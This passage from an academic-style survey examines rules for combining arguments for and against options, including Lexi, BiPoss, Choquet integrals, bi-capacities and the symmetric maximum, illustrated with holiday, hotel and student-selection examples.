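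The proof resembles Franklin's crossing out. Transitivity and preferential independence allow a person to swap one argument for another of the same strength and polarity without changing her preference. She can also remove a pro together with an equally strong con. She starts at the highest level and works down, removing these balanced pairs. At the first level where any argument is left over, it outweighs everything weaker, because it does so under BiPoss. This gives the same result as subtracting the number of cons from the number of pros at each level.

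This proof has a gap, because the step that removes a pro together with an equally strong con assumes that the pair is worth exactly nothing, which the stated conditions do not guarantee. For example, a cautious person might compare the number of strong cons first, then the number of strong pros, then weak cons, then weak pros. Her rule is complete and transitive, satisfies preferential independence, refines BiPoss and preserves the order of single arguments. But it differs from Lexi, because it ranks the rainforest trip below staying at home, while Lexi ranks them equally. The rule of an enthusiast who compares strong pros before strong cons meets the same conditions. Of Luc's holidays, the cautious person chooses b and the enthusiast chooses a.

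The theorem holds if we also assume that a pro and an equally strong con together rank equal to having neither. This assumption is natural for someone who graded her pros and cons by checking which ones offset each other. It is less obvious for someone who calls both a pro and a con "strong" but, like many of the people in the experiments on negativity bias, reacts more to the con.

Lexi gives up negligibility as well as closeness preservation, although Couceiro and colleagues describe it as keeping negligibility. Under Lexi, the landscape and the beach beat the museum alone and the festival alone, but only tie with the two together. Lexi does keep the narrower principle that one strong argument outweighs any number of weaker ones.

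The table compares the seven rules.

| Rule | Complete | Transitive | Satisfies preferential independence | Keeps every strict preference of BiPoss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto | no | yes | no | no |
| BiPoss | yes | strict preference only | no | yes |
| Implicative | no | yes | no | yes |
| Discri | yes | strict preference only | yes | yes |
| BiLexi | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Lexi | yes | yes | yes | yes |
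| Tallying | yes | yes | yes | no |

Lexi is the only rule in the table with no failures, which makes it attractive to anyone who wants all the listed properties. But completeness may not be a reasonable requirement. Dubois and colleagues ask why a person with strong and conflicting feelings should always be able to rank her options, and they count it as a possible strength that BiLexi leaves the options unranked in such cases.

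### One strong con against fifty weak pros

The last column shows the theory's boldest assumption. If a holiday has one strong con, no number of weak pros, whether one or fifty, can make it better than staying at home. This holds under every rule in the table except tallying and Pareto, which leaves the choice open.

A defender can reply that this describes what "strong" means. If Luc thinks that fifty small pleasures would make up for an undemocratic government, the government is not an order of magnitude more important than a pool, and he should not have put them on this kind of scale. The reply is fair, but it limits how fine the scale can be. Luc might want to sort his arguments into ten levels, but an argument at one level would then have to outweigh any number from the level below, and few people who grade something 8 out of 10 mean that it outweighs any number of 7s. With seven arguments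 and the weights that reproduce Lexi, an argument at the top level would count about 40 million times as much as one at the bottom.

Pros and cons must also share one scale of strength, as in Franklin's crossing out. This assumption fails if Luc can't say whether he would take a holiday with only the landscape and the price to consider. He is then left with the Pareto rule, which can't settle even Lucy's easy choice. Couceiro and colleagues note that attempts to combine rankings from unrelated scales often run into impossibility theorems like those in voting theory.

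### When are two cons really one?

Under the rules that count arguments, the result depends on how a person divides her list. Suppose Luc decides that the price and the airline are one complaint and replaces them with a single strong con, "poor value". Option a now has one strong pro and one strong con, so it scores 0 at the strong level under Lexi, while option b still scores −1. Luc switches from b to a, although neither holiday has changed. Under BiLexi, he goes from being unable to decide to choosing a.

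Pareto, BiPoss, the implicative rule and Discri give the same results as before, because under those rules a second strong con adds nothing to the first. This is an advantage of closeness preservation, since nobody can give a complaint more weight by repeating it in different words. But other changes of wording can still affect the results of these rules. If a house buyer splits the strong con "bad neighbourhood" into three medium ones (noise, poor schools and no shops), a single strong pro outweighs all three under BiPoss, whereas it would only have tied with the original con.

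People who assign numerical weights have a similar problem. They often work with a *value tree*, a diagram in which general objectives branch into more specific attributes. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to weight the attributes in trees that divided three objectives into three, four, five or six attributes. People gave significantly more weight to the parts of the tree that had more detail. This happened with several weighting techniques, though somewhat less with those that infer weights from judgements of whole options. Weber and colleagues suggest that spelling out attributes makes them more noticeable and easier to call to mind.

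*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* offers the more specific explanation that people start by dividing the weight equally among the attributes and then adjust too little. With three attributes, each starts at a third. If an analyst splits price into the fare and the hotel bill, each of the four attributes starts at a quarter, so price as a whole starts at a half. Employees of an electric utility weighted the environmental and economic attributes of plans for expanding the power system, once with a hierarchy of attributes and once without, and their answers fitted this explanation. Analysts can also use the model to work back from the weights people gave to an estimate of what they would have been without the bias.

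Splitting is therefore a problem for numerical weights as well as for Lexi, but people who use weights can correct the bias. Someone who has given price a weight of 10 can split it into 6 and 4 and keep the total the same, whereas Luc has no way to record half a strong con.

The evidence on individuals is also weaker than it looks. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, argue that average weights across a large group do not show whether any one person is biased, and that averaging itself pushes weights towards equality. But they also find that weights based only on the rank order of attributes can easily lead to biases, which is a problem for anyone who has only ranks.

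A better reply is to test what counts as one argument by asking, as with the chocolate earlier, whether one part could change while the other stayed the same. The price and the airline pass, since a cheap holiday can involve a terrible airline, so Luc was right to list them separately and should stay with b. But the landscape might pass too. If its mountains and its coast are each a strong pro, option a scores 2 − 2 = 0 and wins again. The test keeps Luc from counting the same thing twice, but it doesn't determine how much detail he should use.

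He could try several reasonable lists and accept Lexi's result only when they all lead to the same choice. His own lists lead to different choices, so he would have to treat the holidays as undecided, which is roughly the result he got from BiPoss.

### Arguments that depend on one another

Preferential independence fails when one argument changes the value of another. A pool is a pro in the sun but hardly matters in the rain, so the weather can reverse a preference between two hotels even when both have the same weather. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and Guillaume (2018), in *How Potential BLFs Can Help to Decide Under Incomplete Knowledge*, deal with this before any counting. In their framework, a person links features of an option to goals she wants to achieve or avoid, and lists the features that can *inhibit* each link. She then applies BiLexi to the goals that remain.

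In their example, a traveller cares most, and equally, about swimming and avoiding an expensive hotel. Free drinks matter less, and avoiding crowds matters least. The first hotel has a pool and an open bar, but the weather will be bad, which inhibits the link between the pool and swimming, so the traveller gets only the free drinks. The second hotel has an open bar, fine weather and four stars. The stars make it expensive but also inhibit the link between fine weather and crowds, which leaves free drinks and a high price. The traveller therefore chooses the first hotel.

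Because she counts goals, two features that serve the same goal count once. A pool and a lake are one reason to go if all she wants is to swim. This removes some of the double counting, though she still has to decide how finely to divide her goals. An inhibitor is all or nothing, so a cloudy day either cancels the swimming or has no effect on it.

### Good and bad by degrees

The rules so far treat every feature as simply for, against or irrelevant. Dubois and colleagues left open how to compare hotels that can be slightly or extremely good on a criterion. Couceiro and colleagues extend BiPoss to such grades with a method named after Michio Sugeno, who in 1974 proposed summarising ratings using only the operations "take the larger" and "take the smaller".

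In the simplest version, each criterion i has an importance πᵢ, and each option has a good grade and a bad grade on it, at least one of which is 0. An argument is then only as strong as the lower of its importance and its grade. Superb sports facilities give Luc a weak pro if he barely cares about sport, and so do barely adequate facilities if he cares a great deal. As in BiPoss, whatever is bad about b counts in favour of a:

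a ≽ b if and only if maxᵢ min(πᵢ, max(aᵢ⁺, bᵢ⁻)) ≥ maxᵢ min(πᵢ, max(bᵢ⁺, aᵢ⁻))

Couceiro and colleagues give a graded version of Luc's list in which b is also slightly cheap and has very good sports facilities, while a has a pool. If sport matters little to him and everything else matters a lot, the holidays still tie, because each side has an argument of the highest strength. Grades add detail but do not remove the drowning effect. They also require Luc to compare how good something is with how much it matters on a single scale.

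The full version gives an importance to every group of criteria, so that arguments can reinforce each other. A late arrival and an early last bus may each be a weak con, but together they leave Luc stranded at the airport. Couceiro and colleagues show that with such group importances, even strict preference may not be transitive. Weak unanimity may also fail, so that b can win overall although a is at least as good on both pros and cons. To guarantee weak unanimity, they need *weak additivity*, the condition that if one group matters at least as much as another, it still does after the same new argument is added to both. Luc's example breaks this condition, because a late arrival and a poor breakfast might matter equally on their own, but adding the early last bus makes only the late arrival serious.

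In *Fuzzy integrals and if then rules*, Dubois, Prade and Rico give each group of criteria one importance for pros and another for cons. They summarise the good and bad grades separately, and the stronger summary becomes the overall value, or 0 if the two are equally strong. Their example has four criteria graded from −5 to 5, which could be a hotel's location, quietness, food and service. A hotel with grades of 5, 0, 5 and −4 has an overall value of 4, because location and food together have an importance of 4 as pros, while bad service has no importance on its own. A hotel with grades of 5, −5, −5 and 5 has a value of −2, because location and service together have no importance as pros, while noise and bad food together have an importance of 2 as cons.

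An evaluation of this kind can be written as if-then rules, which makes it easier to explain to the person it is for. One such rule is that if location and food are both at least 4, and quietness is no worse than −3, the hotel is worth at least 4 overall. Dubois, Prade and Rico call these results preliminary. They have yet to find out when someone can recover the importances behind a given set of if-then rules.

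## How are numerical evaluations for and against combined?

A hotel guest can combine numerical scores in a weighted sum. If the food scores +3 and the quietness −2, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the hotel's total is 1.8 − 0.8 = 1. An extra point for quietness always adds 0.4 to the total, regardless of how good the food is and whether the scores are positive or negative. More general formulas relax these assumptions one at a time.

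### Weights for groups of criteria

*Fuzzy measures and integrals in MCDA* (Grabisch and Labreuche, 2004) gives the example of a university director who selects management students by their marks out of 20. Mathematics and statistics matter a lot to her, but they overlap, because students who are good at one are usually good at the other. If a student is strong in mathematics, the director therefore prefers good marks in languages to good marks in statistics. If a student is weak in mathematics, she prefers good marks in statistics, because the course requires some scientific ability.

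| Student | Mathematics | Statistics | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 13 | 7 |
| B | 16 | 11 | 9 |
| C | 6 | 13 | 7 |
| D | 6 | 11 | 9 |

The director prefers B to A and C to D. In each pair, one has two more marks in statistics and the other has two more in languages. No weighted sum can reproduce her preferences, because languages would need a higher weight than statistics for the first pair and a lower weight for the second.

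The remedy is to give weights to groups of criteria as well as to single ones. A *capacity* μ assigns a weight to every set of criteria. The empty set has weight 0, the full set has weight 1, and adding a criterion to a set never lowers its weight. The weight of a set need not equal the sum of the weights of its members. These invented weights suit the director:

| Set of subjects | Weight |
|---|---|
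| Mathematics | 0.5 |
| Statistics | 0.5 |
| Languages | 0.3 |
| Mathematics and statistics | 0.6 |
| Mathematics and languages | 0.9 |
| Statistics and languages | 0.9 |
| All three | 1 |

The *Choquet integral* uses a capacity to combine a list of scores into one number. Student A has at least 7 marks in every subject, so the first 7 marks have a weight of 1. Only mathematics and statistics contribute between 7 and 13, so these 6 marks have a weight of 0.6. The last 3 marks, from 13 to 16, come from mathematics alone and have a weight of 0.5. The total is 7 × 1 + 6 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.5 = 12.1.

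In general, one sorts the scores from lowest to highest, x₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ x₍ₙ₎, sets x₍₀₎ = 0, and computes

C_μ(x) = Σᵢ (x₍ᵢ₎ − x₍ᵢ₋₁₎) · μ({(i), …, (n)})

where {(i), …, (n)} is the set of criteria from position i upwards. Student B gets 12.7, C gets 9.9 and D gets 9.7, which matches both of the director's preferences.

Mathematics and statistics each weigh 0.5 but together weigh only 0.6, so they partly duplicate each other. Languages weigh 0.3, and mathematics and languages together weigh 0.9, more than the sum of their separate weights, so they reinforce each other. The Choquet integral would be a weighted sum if the weight of every set equaled the sum of its members' weights. With two criteria, it equals the lower score if each criterion alone weighs 0, and the higher score if each alone weighs 1.

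In such a model, a criterion's weight on its own is a poor guide to its importance. Languages have the lowest weight on their own, but they add 0.4 to the weight of mathematics and statistics together. Grabisch and Labreuche measure importance with the *Shapley value*, a concept from game theory. It is the average weight a criterion adds, taken over all the orders in which the full set can be built up. For the director, the Shapley value is about 0.37 for languages and 0.32 for each of the other subjects.

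### Splitting gains from losses

All these marks are positive. When scores can also be negative, a formula that works well for positive scores can give absurd results. *Bipolar Fuzzy Integrals* (Greco and Rindone, 2012) shows this with the Shilkret integral, a relative of the Choquet integral. It multiplies each score by the weight of the set of criteria on which the option scores at least as high, and takes the largest product. An option with scores of −100, −100, −100 and 1 then gets a value equal to the weight of the fourth criterion, which is never negative. The three scores of −100 have no effect on the result. Greco and Rindone repair the formula by evaluating the positive and negative scores separately.

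Tversky and Kahneman had done the same for gambles in cumulative prospect theory. Suppose a coin toss wins €100 or loses €60. A person might give a 50 per cent chance of winning a weight of 0.4 and a 50 per cent chance of losing a weight of 0.5. If we ignore any curvature in how she values money, the gamble is worth 40 − 30 = 10 to her. With several possible gains and losses, she computes one Choquet integral for the gains and another for the losses, and subtracts:

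CPT(x) = C_μ⁺(x⁺) − C_μ⁻(x⁻)

Here x⁺ keeps the positive scores and replaces the negative ones with 0, while x⁻ keeps the absolute values of the negative scores and replaces the positive ones with 0. The capacities μ⁺ and μ⁻ can differ.

Probabilities do not appear in this formula. They come in only when a theorist derives each capacity from them, by applying a distorting function to the probability of each event. Grabisch and Labreuche (2007), in *Bi-capacities Part II*, accordingly treat the items that receive scores as either states of the world or criteria. The translation looks like this:

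| Symbol | Choice under risk | Choice with several criteria |
|---|---|---|
| i | a possible state of the world | a criterion |
| xᵢ | the gain or loss in that state | the score on that criterion, measured from neutral |
| μ⁺(A) | the weight of event A when it brings gains | the weight of the criteria in A when the option is good on them |
| μ⁻(B) | the weight of event B when it brings losses | the weight of the criteria in B when the option is bad on them |

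The same formula applies to gambles and to criteria, but the two situations differ. Money has the same unit in every state of the world, whereas someone comparing cars has to put speed and price on a common scale before she can use the formula. Only one state will occur, so a gambler never receives both the gain and the loss, while a car buyer gets the good speed and the bad price together. A con is therefore more likely to change how much a pro is worth with criteria than with gambles, and the formula does not allow for this.

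Grabisch and colleagues make explicit the assumption that weights for and against can be combined by subtraction. They define μ⁺ from the values of options that are satisfactory on some criteria and neutral on the others, and μ⁻ from the values of options that are unacceptable on some criteria and neutral on the others. An option that mixes satisfactory and unacceptable levels also needs a value, and the simplest idea is to subtract its μ⁻ weight from its μ⁺ weight. Anyone who uses the formula for criteria accepts this assumption, but people's judgements about mixed options could contradict it.

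### When moving the zero changes the ranking

Two special cases of the formula need only one capacity, μ. The *symmetric* Choquet integral, also called the Šipoš integral, uses μ for both gains and losses. The ordinary Choquet integral, called *asymmetric* when some scores are negative, uses μ for gains, but for losses it gives each set of criteria the weight 1 − μ(the criteria outside the set).

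Suppose Luc scores hotels on food and quietness. Each criterion has a weight of 0.3 on its own, but the two together have a weight of 1, so he cares a lot about having both. Hotel X has excellent food but is rather noisy, scoring (4, −2). Hotel Y is neutral on both, scoring (0, 0).

Under the symmetric integral, hotel X gets 4 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. Under the ordinary integral, noise has a weight of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, because the weight of the full set falls by that much when quietness is removed. Hotel X then gets 4 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.7 = −0.2. Hotel Y gets 0 under both integrals, so Luc chooses X under the symmetric integral and Y under the ordinary one.

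Suppose Luc lowers his neutral level by two points on both criteria, which adds 2 to every score. The hotels' scores become (6, 0) and (2, 2). With no negative scores left, the two integrals give the same results.

| Integral | Scores | Hotel X | Hotel Y | Luc's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | original | −0.2 | 0 | Y |
| Ordinary | raised by 2 | 1.8 | 2 | Y |
| Symmetric | original | 0.6 | 0 | X |
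| Symmetric | raised by 2 | 1.8 | 2 | Y |

The ranking has reversed under the symmetric integral but not under the ordinary one. With these weights, the ordinary integral equals 0.3 times the food score, plus 0.3 times the quietness score, plus 0.4 times the lower of the two. Adding 2 to both scores raises every hotel's total by 2, so it cannot change the ranking. Under the symmetric integral, the term with 0.4 applies only when both scores are on the same side of zero. This term never adds anything to Hotel X's total, but it adds 0.8 to Hotel Y's when its two neutral scores become good.

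An analyst who uses the symmetric integral therefore has to know where Luc's neutral level is. With the ordinary integral, she can put the zero anywhere, as with ordinary utility, as long as she moves it by the same amount on every criterion. But the weights for pros then determine the weights for cons. If good food alone has a weight of 0.3, noise alone must have a weight of 0.7, and Luc may not agree. With two separate capacities, he can choose both weights himself. If the weights are additive, the two integrals are the same weighted sum. A meaningful zero therefore matters to this kind of ranking only when criteria interact or when pros and cons have different weights.

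### When a con changes the weight of a pro

Even two separate capacities cannot represent some reasonable preferences. Suppose the university director treats a mark of 10 as neutral. She thinks languages matter more than statistics for students who are good at mathematics, and less than statistics for students who are bad at it. She considers four more students.

| Student | Mathematics | Statistics | Languages | Scores measured from 10 |
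|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 14 | 16 | 7 | 4, 6, −3 |
| F | 14 | 15 | 8 | 4, 5, −2 |
| G | 9 | 16 | 7 | −1, 6, −3 |
| H | 9 | 15 | 8 | −1, 5, −2 |

By her rule, F is better than E and G is better than H. The ordinary Choquet integral cannot reproduce both preferences, because all four students are best at statistics and worst at languages, and the integral works like a weighted sum with fixed weights for options with the same order of scores. Greco and Rindone recall a theorem by David Schmeidler in which two properties define the integral. One is a version of this fixed-weight property, and the other is that an option with the same score on every criterion gets that score overall.

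The prospect theory formula also fails. F has one mark less than E in statistics, which lowers its score by μ⁺(statistics), and one mark more in languages, which reduces its losses by μ⁻(languages). F therefore scores higher than E only if μ⁻(languages) is larger than μ⁺(statistics). G and H differ in the same way, so G scores higher than H only if μ⁺(statistics) is larger. The mathematics mark, which changed the director's preference, cancels out in both comparisons.

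Grabisch and Labreuche's solution is the *bi-capacity*, a function v(A, B) of two sets of criteria with no member in common. It gives the overall value of an option that is satisfactory on the criteria in A, unacceptable on those in B and neutral on the rest. In *Bi-capacities Part I*, Grabisch and Labreuche (2007) require that v(∅, ∅) = 0, that adding a criterion to A never lowers v, and that adding one to B never raises it. They usually also set v(N, ∅) = 1 and v(∅, N) = −1, where N is the set of all criteria. The prospect theory formula is the special case in which v(A, B) = μ⁺(A) − μ⁻(B) for all A and B.

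Similarly, in voting theory, Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover studied votes in which members may vote yes, vote no or abstain, so that the outcome depends on two sets of voters, those in favour and those against. If a Security Council resolution is given a value of 1 when it passes and 0 when it fails, a permanent member's vote against lowers the value by 1 when nine others are in favour. It has no effect when only eight are, so no fixed weight could represent that vote.

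To extend a bi-capacity to all scores, one sorts the criteria by the size of their scores, ignoring the signs:

C_v(x) = Σᵢ (|x₍ᵢ₎| − |x₍ᵢ₋₁₎|) · v(Aᵢ, Bᵢ)

Here Aᵢ contains the criteria from position i upwards with positive scores, and Bᵢ contains those with negative scores. Luc's hotel X scores 4 on food and −2 on quietness, so both criteria count up to a strength of 2, and only food counts from 2 to 4. The hotel's value is 2 × v({food}, {quietness}) + 2 × v({food}, ∅).

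Under the symmetric integral, v({food}, {quietness}) is 0.3 − 0.3 = 0 and v({food}, ∅) is 0.3, so hotel X gets 0.6, as before. But suppose Luc finds it hard to enjoy a good dinner in a noisy room, so he would prefer a neutral hotel to one with satisfactory food and unacceptable noise. If v({food}, {quietness}) is −0.2, hotel X gets 2 × (−0.2) + 2 × 0.3 = 0.2, which is still better than hotel Y, but by much less.

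The same method works for the director. Writing M, S and L for the subjects, she could use these values:

| Satisfactory subjects | Unacceptable subjects | v |
|---|---|---|
| S | none | 0.3 |
| M, S | none | 0.7 |
| S | L | 0.1 |
| M, S | L | 0.2 |
| S | M, L | −0.3 |

Student E gets 3 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.9, F gets 2.1, G gets 0.8 and H gets 0.7. Being poor at languages lowers the value of a student who is good at both mathematics and statistics by 0.5, but lowers the value of one who is good at statistics alone by only 0.2.

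A bi-capacity still cannot always represent the director's rule. Grabisch and Labreuche change E's scores to (2, 6, −4) and F's to (2, 5, −3). Both students are still good at mathematics, so by her rule F should still be better. But that requires v({S}, {L}) to be negative, and her preference for G over H requires it to be positive. Mathematics affects only the first 2 points of strength, and the students differ above that level. Grabisch and Labreuche respond that such a slight advantage in mathematics should no longer count against so large a weakness in languages, so E should win. The director may agree when she sees the marks, but if she insists on her rule, she needs a different model.

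### Keeping two totals

A bi-capacity combines the pros and cons into a single signed number. To keep them separate, Salvatore Greco, Benedetto Matarazzo and Roman Słowiński proposed the *bipolar capacity*, which assigns two non-negative numbers to each pair of sets of criteria (A, B). The first, ζ⁺(A, B), measures how much the criteria in A count in favour of an option when those in B oppose it. The second, ζ⁻(A, B), measures how much the criteria in B count against the option when those in A support it.

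Suppose the noise reduces the weight of the food from 0.3 to 0.1 but keeps its own weight of 0.3. The same layered calculation, applied to each side, gives hotel X 2 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.3 = 0.8 in its favour and 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 against it. The difference is again 0.2. Instead of subtracting, Luc can compare the totals for and against separately, as under the Pareto rule. He then cannot rank the two hotels, because hotel Y has 0 on both sides, which makes X better on the total for and worse on the total against.

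Grabisch and Labreuche argued in 2004 that bipolar capacities add nothing to bi-capacities in this setting. With the formula they examined, when scores tie in strength, the result depends on which criterion is listed first. A hotel with scores of (2, −2) and the weights above would get either −0.4 or 0. Ruling this out forces the two numbers to reduce to a bi-capacity. In 2008, Grabisch and colleagues, including Greco, gave a formula that avoids the problem by treating both sides in layers of equal strength, as in the calculation for hotel X. The net value then depends only on ζ⁺ − ζ⁻, so someone who only wants a ranking can use a bi-capacity. The second number is useful for seeing the two totals or leaving some options unranked.

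These models still assume that each criterion is either good or bad for a given option. But a car buyer may find a speed of 150 km/h both too slow and fast enough. To handle such cases, Grabisch and colleagues allow the same criterion to appear in both the good set and the bad set. Each criterion can then be good, bad, both or neither, which gives 4ⁿ combinations for n criteria, or 1,024 for five.

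### Where the numbers come from

The user of these formulas has to supply the scores and the weights. Grabisch and Labreuche start from the neutral (0) and satisfactory (1) levels described earlier and add an unacceptable level (−1). If 10 is neutral for the director, she might say that 16 is satisfactory and 4 is unacceptable. Grabisch and Labreuche do not expect users to compare levels on different criteria directly, for example by saying whether they prefer a fuel consumption of 5 litres per 100 km to a top speed of 200 km/h.

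To assign numbers to the levels between these points, the analyst uses MACBETH, a questioning method developed by Carlos Bana e Costa and Jean-Claude Vansnick. The analyst shows the director two imaginary students who have neutral marks in everything except one subject, and asks whose marks are more attractive and whether the difference is very weak, weak, moderate, strong, very strong or extreme. A program checks whether any set of numbers fits all her answers and, if so, calculates one. The analyst does this separately for marks above and below neutral, because an extra mark may matter more on one side than on the other.

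The weights come from asking her the same kind of question about imaginary students whose marks mix the reference levels. One such student might have 16 in statistics, 4 in languages and 10 in mathematics. If her answers place this student a tenth of the way from one with 10 in everything to one with 16 in everything, then v({S}, {L}) is 0.1. This gives the weights a concrete meaning, which is an advantage over asking her how important languages are.

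The usual convention of setting v(N, ∅) to 1 and v(∅, N) to −1 assumes that an option unacceptable in every way is exactly as bad as an option satisfactory in every way is good. Many people would disagree, so Grabisch and colleagues fix only v(N, ∅) = 1 and v(∅, ∅) = 0. They determine v(∅, N) from the answers, and it might be −2.

The questions determine the value only at the reference levels, and the formula fills in the rest. Grabisch and colleagues describe the Choquet integral as a way of drawing straight lines between reference options, using as few of those options as possible for each calculation. Grabisch and Labreuche prove that it is the only formula that matches the reference options, never falls when a score rises, responds in proportion when the weights change, and remains consistent when the scores' unit and zero change. Their theorem for bi-capacities uses similar conditions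 and one about symmetry. These are reasonable requirements for a measurement, but they are not findings about how people think. Two directors could agree about every reference student and still disagree about a student with 13 in statistics and 8 in languages.

### Reducing the number of questions

With five criteria, a capacity has 2⁵ = 32 values, because each criterion is either in a set or not. Separate capacities for pros and cons together have 64. A bi-capacity has 3⁵ = 243, because each criterion can be satisfactory, neutral or unacceptable. A few of these values are fixed in advance, but asking about the rest is still a lot of work, because even a single capacity requires 32 imaginary options, which make 496 pairs.

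Analysts therefore usually ask people to judge a few realistic options and let a computer find weights that reproduce the answers. Grabisch and Labreuche report that ten well-chosen examples are generally enough for a capacity with five criteria. They estimate that a bi-capacity might need 80, which they think is more than anyone could stand. With too few examples, many sets of weights fit equally well, and a standard optimisation program may return an odd set with many values close to 0 or 1. One remedy is to choose the weights that reproduce the stated preferences by the widest margin. Another is to start from equal weights and change them only as much as needed to match the answers.

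A different approach is to use a simpler, *2-additive* model, in which criteria can interact in pairs but not in larger groups. With five criteria, a 2-additive bi-capacity has ten weights for single criteria (five as pros and five as cons), ten interactions between two pros, ten between two cons, and twenty between a pro and a con. The totals for "everything satisfactory" and "everything unacceptable" are fixed, which leaves 48 numbers to determine. Grabisch and Labreuche give 47, but counting the terms they list also leads to 48.

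The *bipolar ordered weighted average* is simpler still. It assigns weights to positions in a ranking rather than to particular criteria. The largest pro gets one weight, the second largest gets another, and so on, with a separate list of weights for cons. A cautious person could give most of the weight for cons to the worst one. This method needs only eight numbers, but it cannot make price matter more than colour.

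| Model with five criteria | Numbers to determine |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 4 |
| Bipolar ordered weighted average | 8 |
| Two 2-additive capacities | 28 |
| One capacity | 30 |
| 2-additive bi-capacity | 48 |
| Two capacities | 60 |
| Bi-capacity | 240 |

Questioning can also stop before the weights are known. In question-by-question elicitation, a program keeps every set of weights that fits the answers so far. For each option, it calculates the most the person could lose by choosing it under any of these sets. She then compares the option whose maximum loss is smallest with its strongest rival, and each answer rules out some of the weights. Once that maximum loss is small enough, the program recommends the option. This method is efficient for choosing from a fixed list of hotels, but it may leave the weights too uncertain to predict her opinion of a new hotel.

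### Bi-capacities in use

*Dealing with Interaction Between Bipolar Multiple Criteria Preferences in PROMETHEE Methods* (Corrente, Figueira and Greco, 2012) adds a 2-additive bi-capacity to PROMETHEE, a popular family of decision methods. PROMETHEE compares options in pairs, one criterion at a time. For example, a buyer might ignore price differences of up to €10 and fully prefer the cheaper item once the difference reaches €50. A difference of €30 is halfway between the two, so it gives a preference of 0.5. The standard method combines these preferences in a weighted sum, then calculates how strongly each option beats the others on average and how strongly they beat it. PROMETHEE I keeps the two averages separate and may leave options unranked, while PROMETHEE II subtracts the second from the first.

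In the bipolar version, criteria can interact in three ways. Fast cars usually also accelerate well, so top speed and acceleration together count for less than the sum of their weights. Fast cars are usually expensive, so a car that is both fast and cheap gets a bonus. And poor looks reduce the importance of speed. Suppose one car is clearly faster and another clearly better-looking, and speed has a weight of 0.4 and looks 0.3. Without this interaction, the faster car leads by 0.1. If the difference in looks reduces the weight of speed by 0.2, the faster car trails by 0.1.

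Zero in this method again means no difference between the two cars, so if both are equally ugly, their looks do not reduce the weight of speed. A buyer who cares less about speed in any ugly car would need a scale with a neutral level for looks.

Corrente and colleagues also suggest fitting the model in stages. The analyst first checks whether ordinary weights can reproduce the person's answers. If not, the analyst allows interactions among pros and among cons, and adds interactions between pros and cons only if that also fails. If the full model does not fit, some answers contradict its basic conditions, and the analyst can help the person find and reconsider those answers. When many sets of weights fit, Corrente and colleagues distinguish preferences that hold under all of them from preferences that hold under at least one.

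Engineers can avoid the tiresome questions by learning the weights from data. Vakharia and Du (2024), in *Bi-capacity Choquet Integral for Sensor Fusion with Label Uncertainty*, combined images from an ordinary camera and a thermal camera to find pedestrians in the dark. A bi-capacity can treat a signal that responds to street lamps and traffic cones as evidence against a pedestrian, whereas an ordinary capacity can at most ignore it.

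Vakharia and Du measured how well each method separated pedestrians from background on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their best bi-capacity scored 0.711, compared with 0.634 to 0.650 for three methods with ordinary capacities, but the thermal signal alone scored 0.812. That bi-capacity dropped the requirement that v(∅, ∅) = 0, and it learned a value of −0.82 for one signal when that signal was positive and nothing opposed it. The version that kept this neutral point scored 0.654, hardly better than an ordinary capacity. The experiment therefore supports negative weights more than a bipolar scale with a true zero.

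### Bipolar fuzzy sets

Many applied studies use *bipolar fuzzy sets*, which Wen-Ran Zhang introduced in the 1990s, to rank suppliers, building sites and machines. Each option gets two grades on each criterion. The positive grade, from 0 to 1, measures how far the option has a desired property, and the negative grade, from 0 to −1, measures how far it has the opposite property. The representation is therefore bivariate, although the name suggests a single axis.

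To rank options, authors usually combine the two grades p and n into a score, commonly (1 + p + n)/2. A hotel with grades of 0.8 and −0.8 then scores 0.5, as does one with grades of 0.1 and −0.1. Authors commonly break such ties by preferring the option with the larger (p − n)/2, which is 0.8 for the first hotel and 0.1 for the second. Under this rule, the guest should choose the hotel she has strong mixed feelings about over the one she hardly cares about.

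Both steps need a justification beyond the definition of a bipolar fuzzy set. The score assumes that good and bad grades have equal weight. The tie-break favors a hotel that evokes strong mixed feelings, although the negativity bias would make those feelings count against it. The reverse tie-break would be just as easy to define and would suit a cautious guest better.

Some formulas for combining criteria are harder to defend. One common average raises the size of each negative grade to the power of its weight, then multiplies the results. If a hotel has negative grades of −0.9 for noise, −0.9 for dirt and 0 for price, the combined negative grade is 0, because the one criterion without a fault cancels the faults in the other two. An analyst who asked the guest about such a hotel, as in the MACBETH interviews, would discover the problem immediately.

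## Does the order in which pros and cons are combined matter?

The rules so far start from a complete list, but people often find reasons one at a time. Franklin noted his over several days, and Luc might change his opinion of a hotel with every review he reads. To keep a running score, Luc needs an operation ∘ that combines his current score with the next argument. Suppose his scale runs from −1 to 1, with 0 as the neutral level.

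The order of the arguments makes no difference if the operation is *commutative*, so that x ∘ y = y ∘ x, and *associative*, so that (x ∘ y) ∘ z = x ∘ (y ∘ z). Associativity means that the grouping does not change the result. Ordinary addition has both properties, but two pros of 0.8 add up to 1.6, which is off the scale. Luc could cut off every sum at 1 and −1, but then the operation is no longer associative. Suppose he has pros of 0.8 and 0.5 and a con of −0.5. If he adds the two pros first, he cuts their sum from 1.3 to 1, and the con brings it down to 0.5. If he first cancels 0.5 against −0.5, he ends up with 0.8.

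### When the strongest argument wins

Grabisch (2007), in *The Möbius transform on symmetric ordered structures*, looks for an operation that needs only a ranking of strengths. His *symmetric maximum* keeps whichever of two values is further from 0, and gives 0 if they are equal and opposite:

x ∘ y = sign(x + y) · max(|x|, |y|)

Here sign is 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative number and 0 for 0. As in BiPoss, a weaker argument has no effect when there is a stronger one.

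Suppose a hotel has a superb view (0.8), terrible noise (−0.8) and a decent breakfast (0.5). If Luc reads about them in that order, the view and the noise cancel, and the breakfast gives a final score of 0.5. If he reads about the noise and the breakfast first, the noise overrides the breakfast, and the view then cancels the noise:

- (0.8 ∘ −0.8) ∘ 0.5 = 0 ∘ 0.5 = 0.5
- 0.8 ∘ (−0.8 ∘ 0.5) = 0.8 ∘ −0.8 = 0

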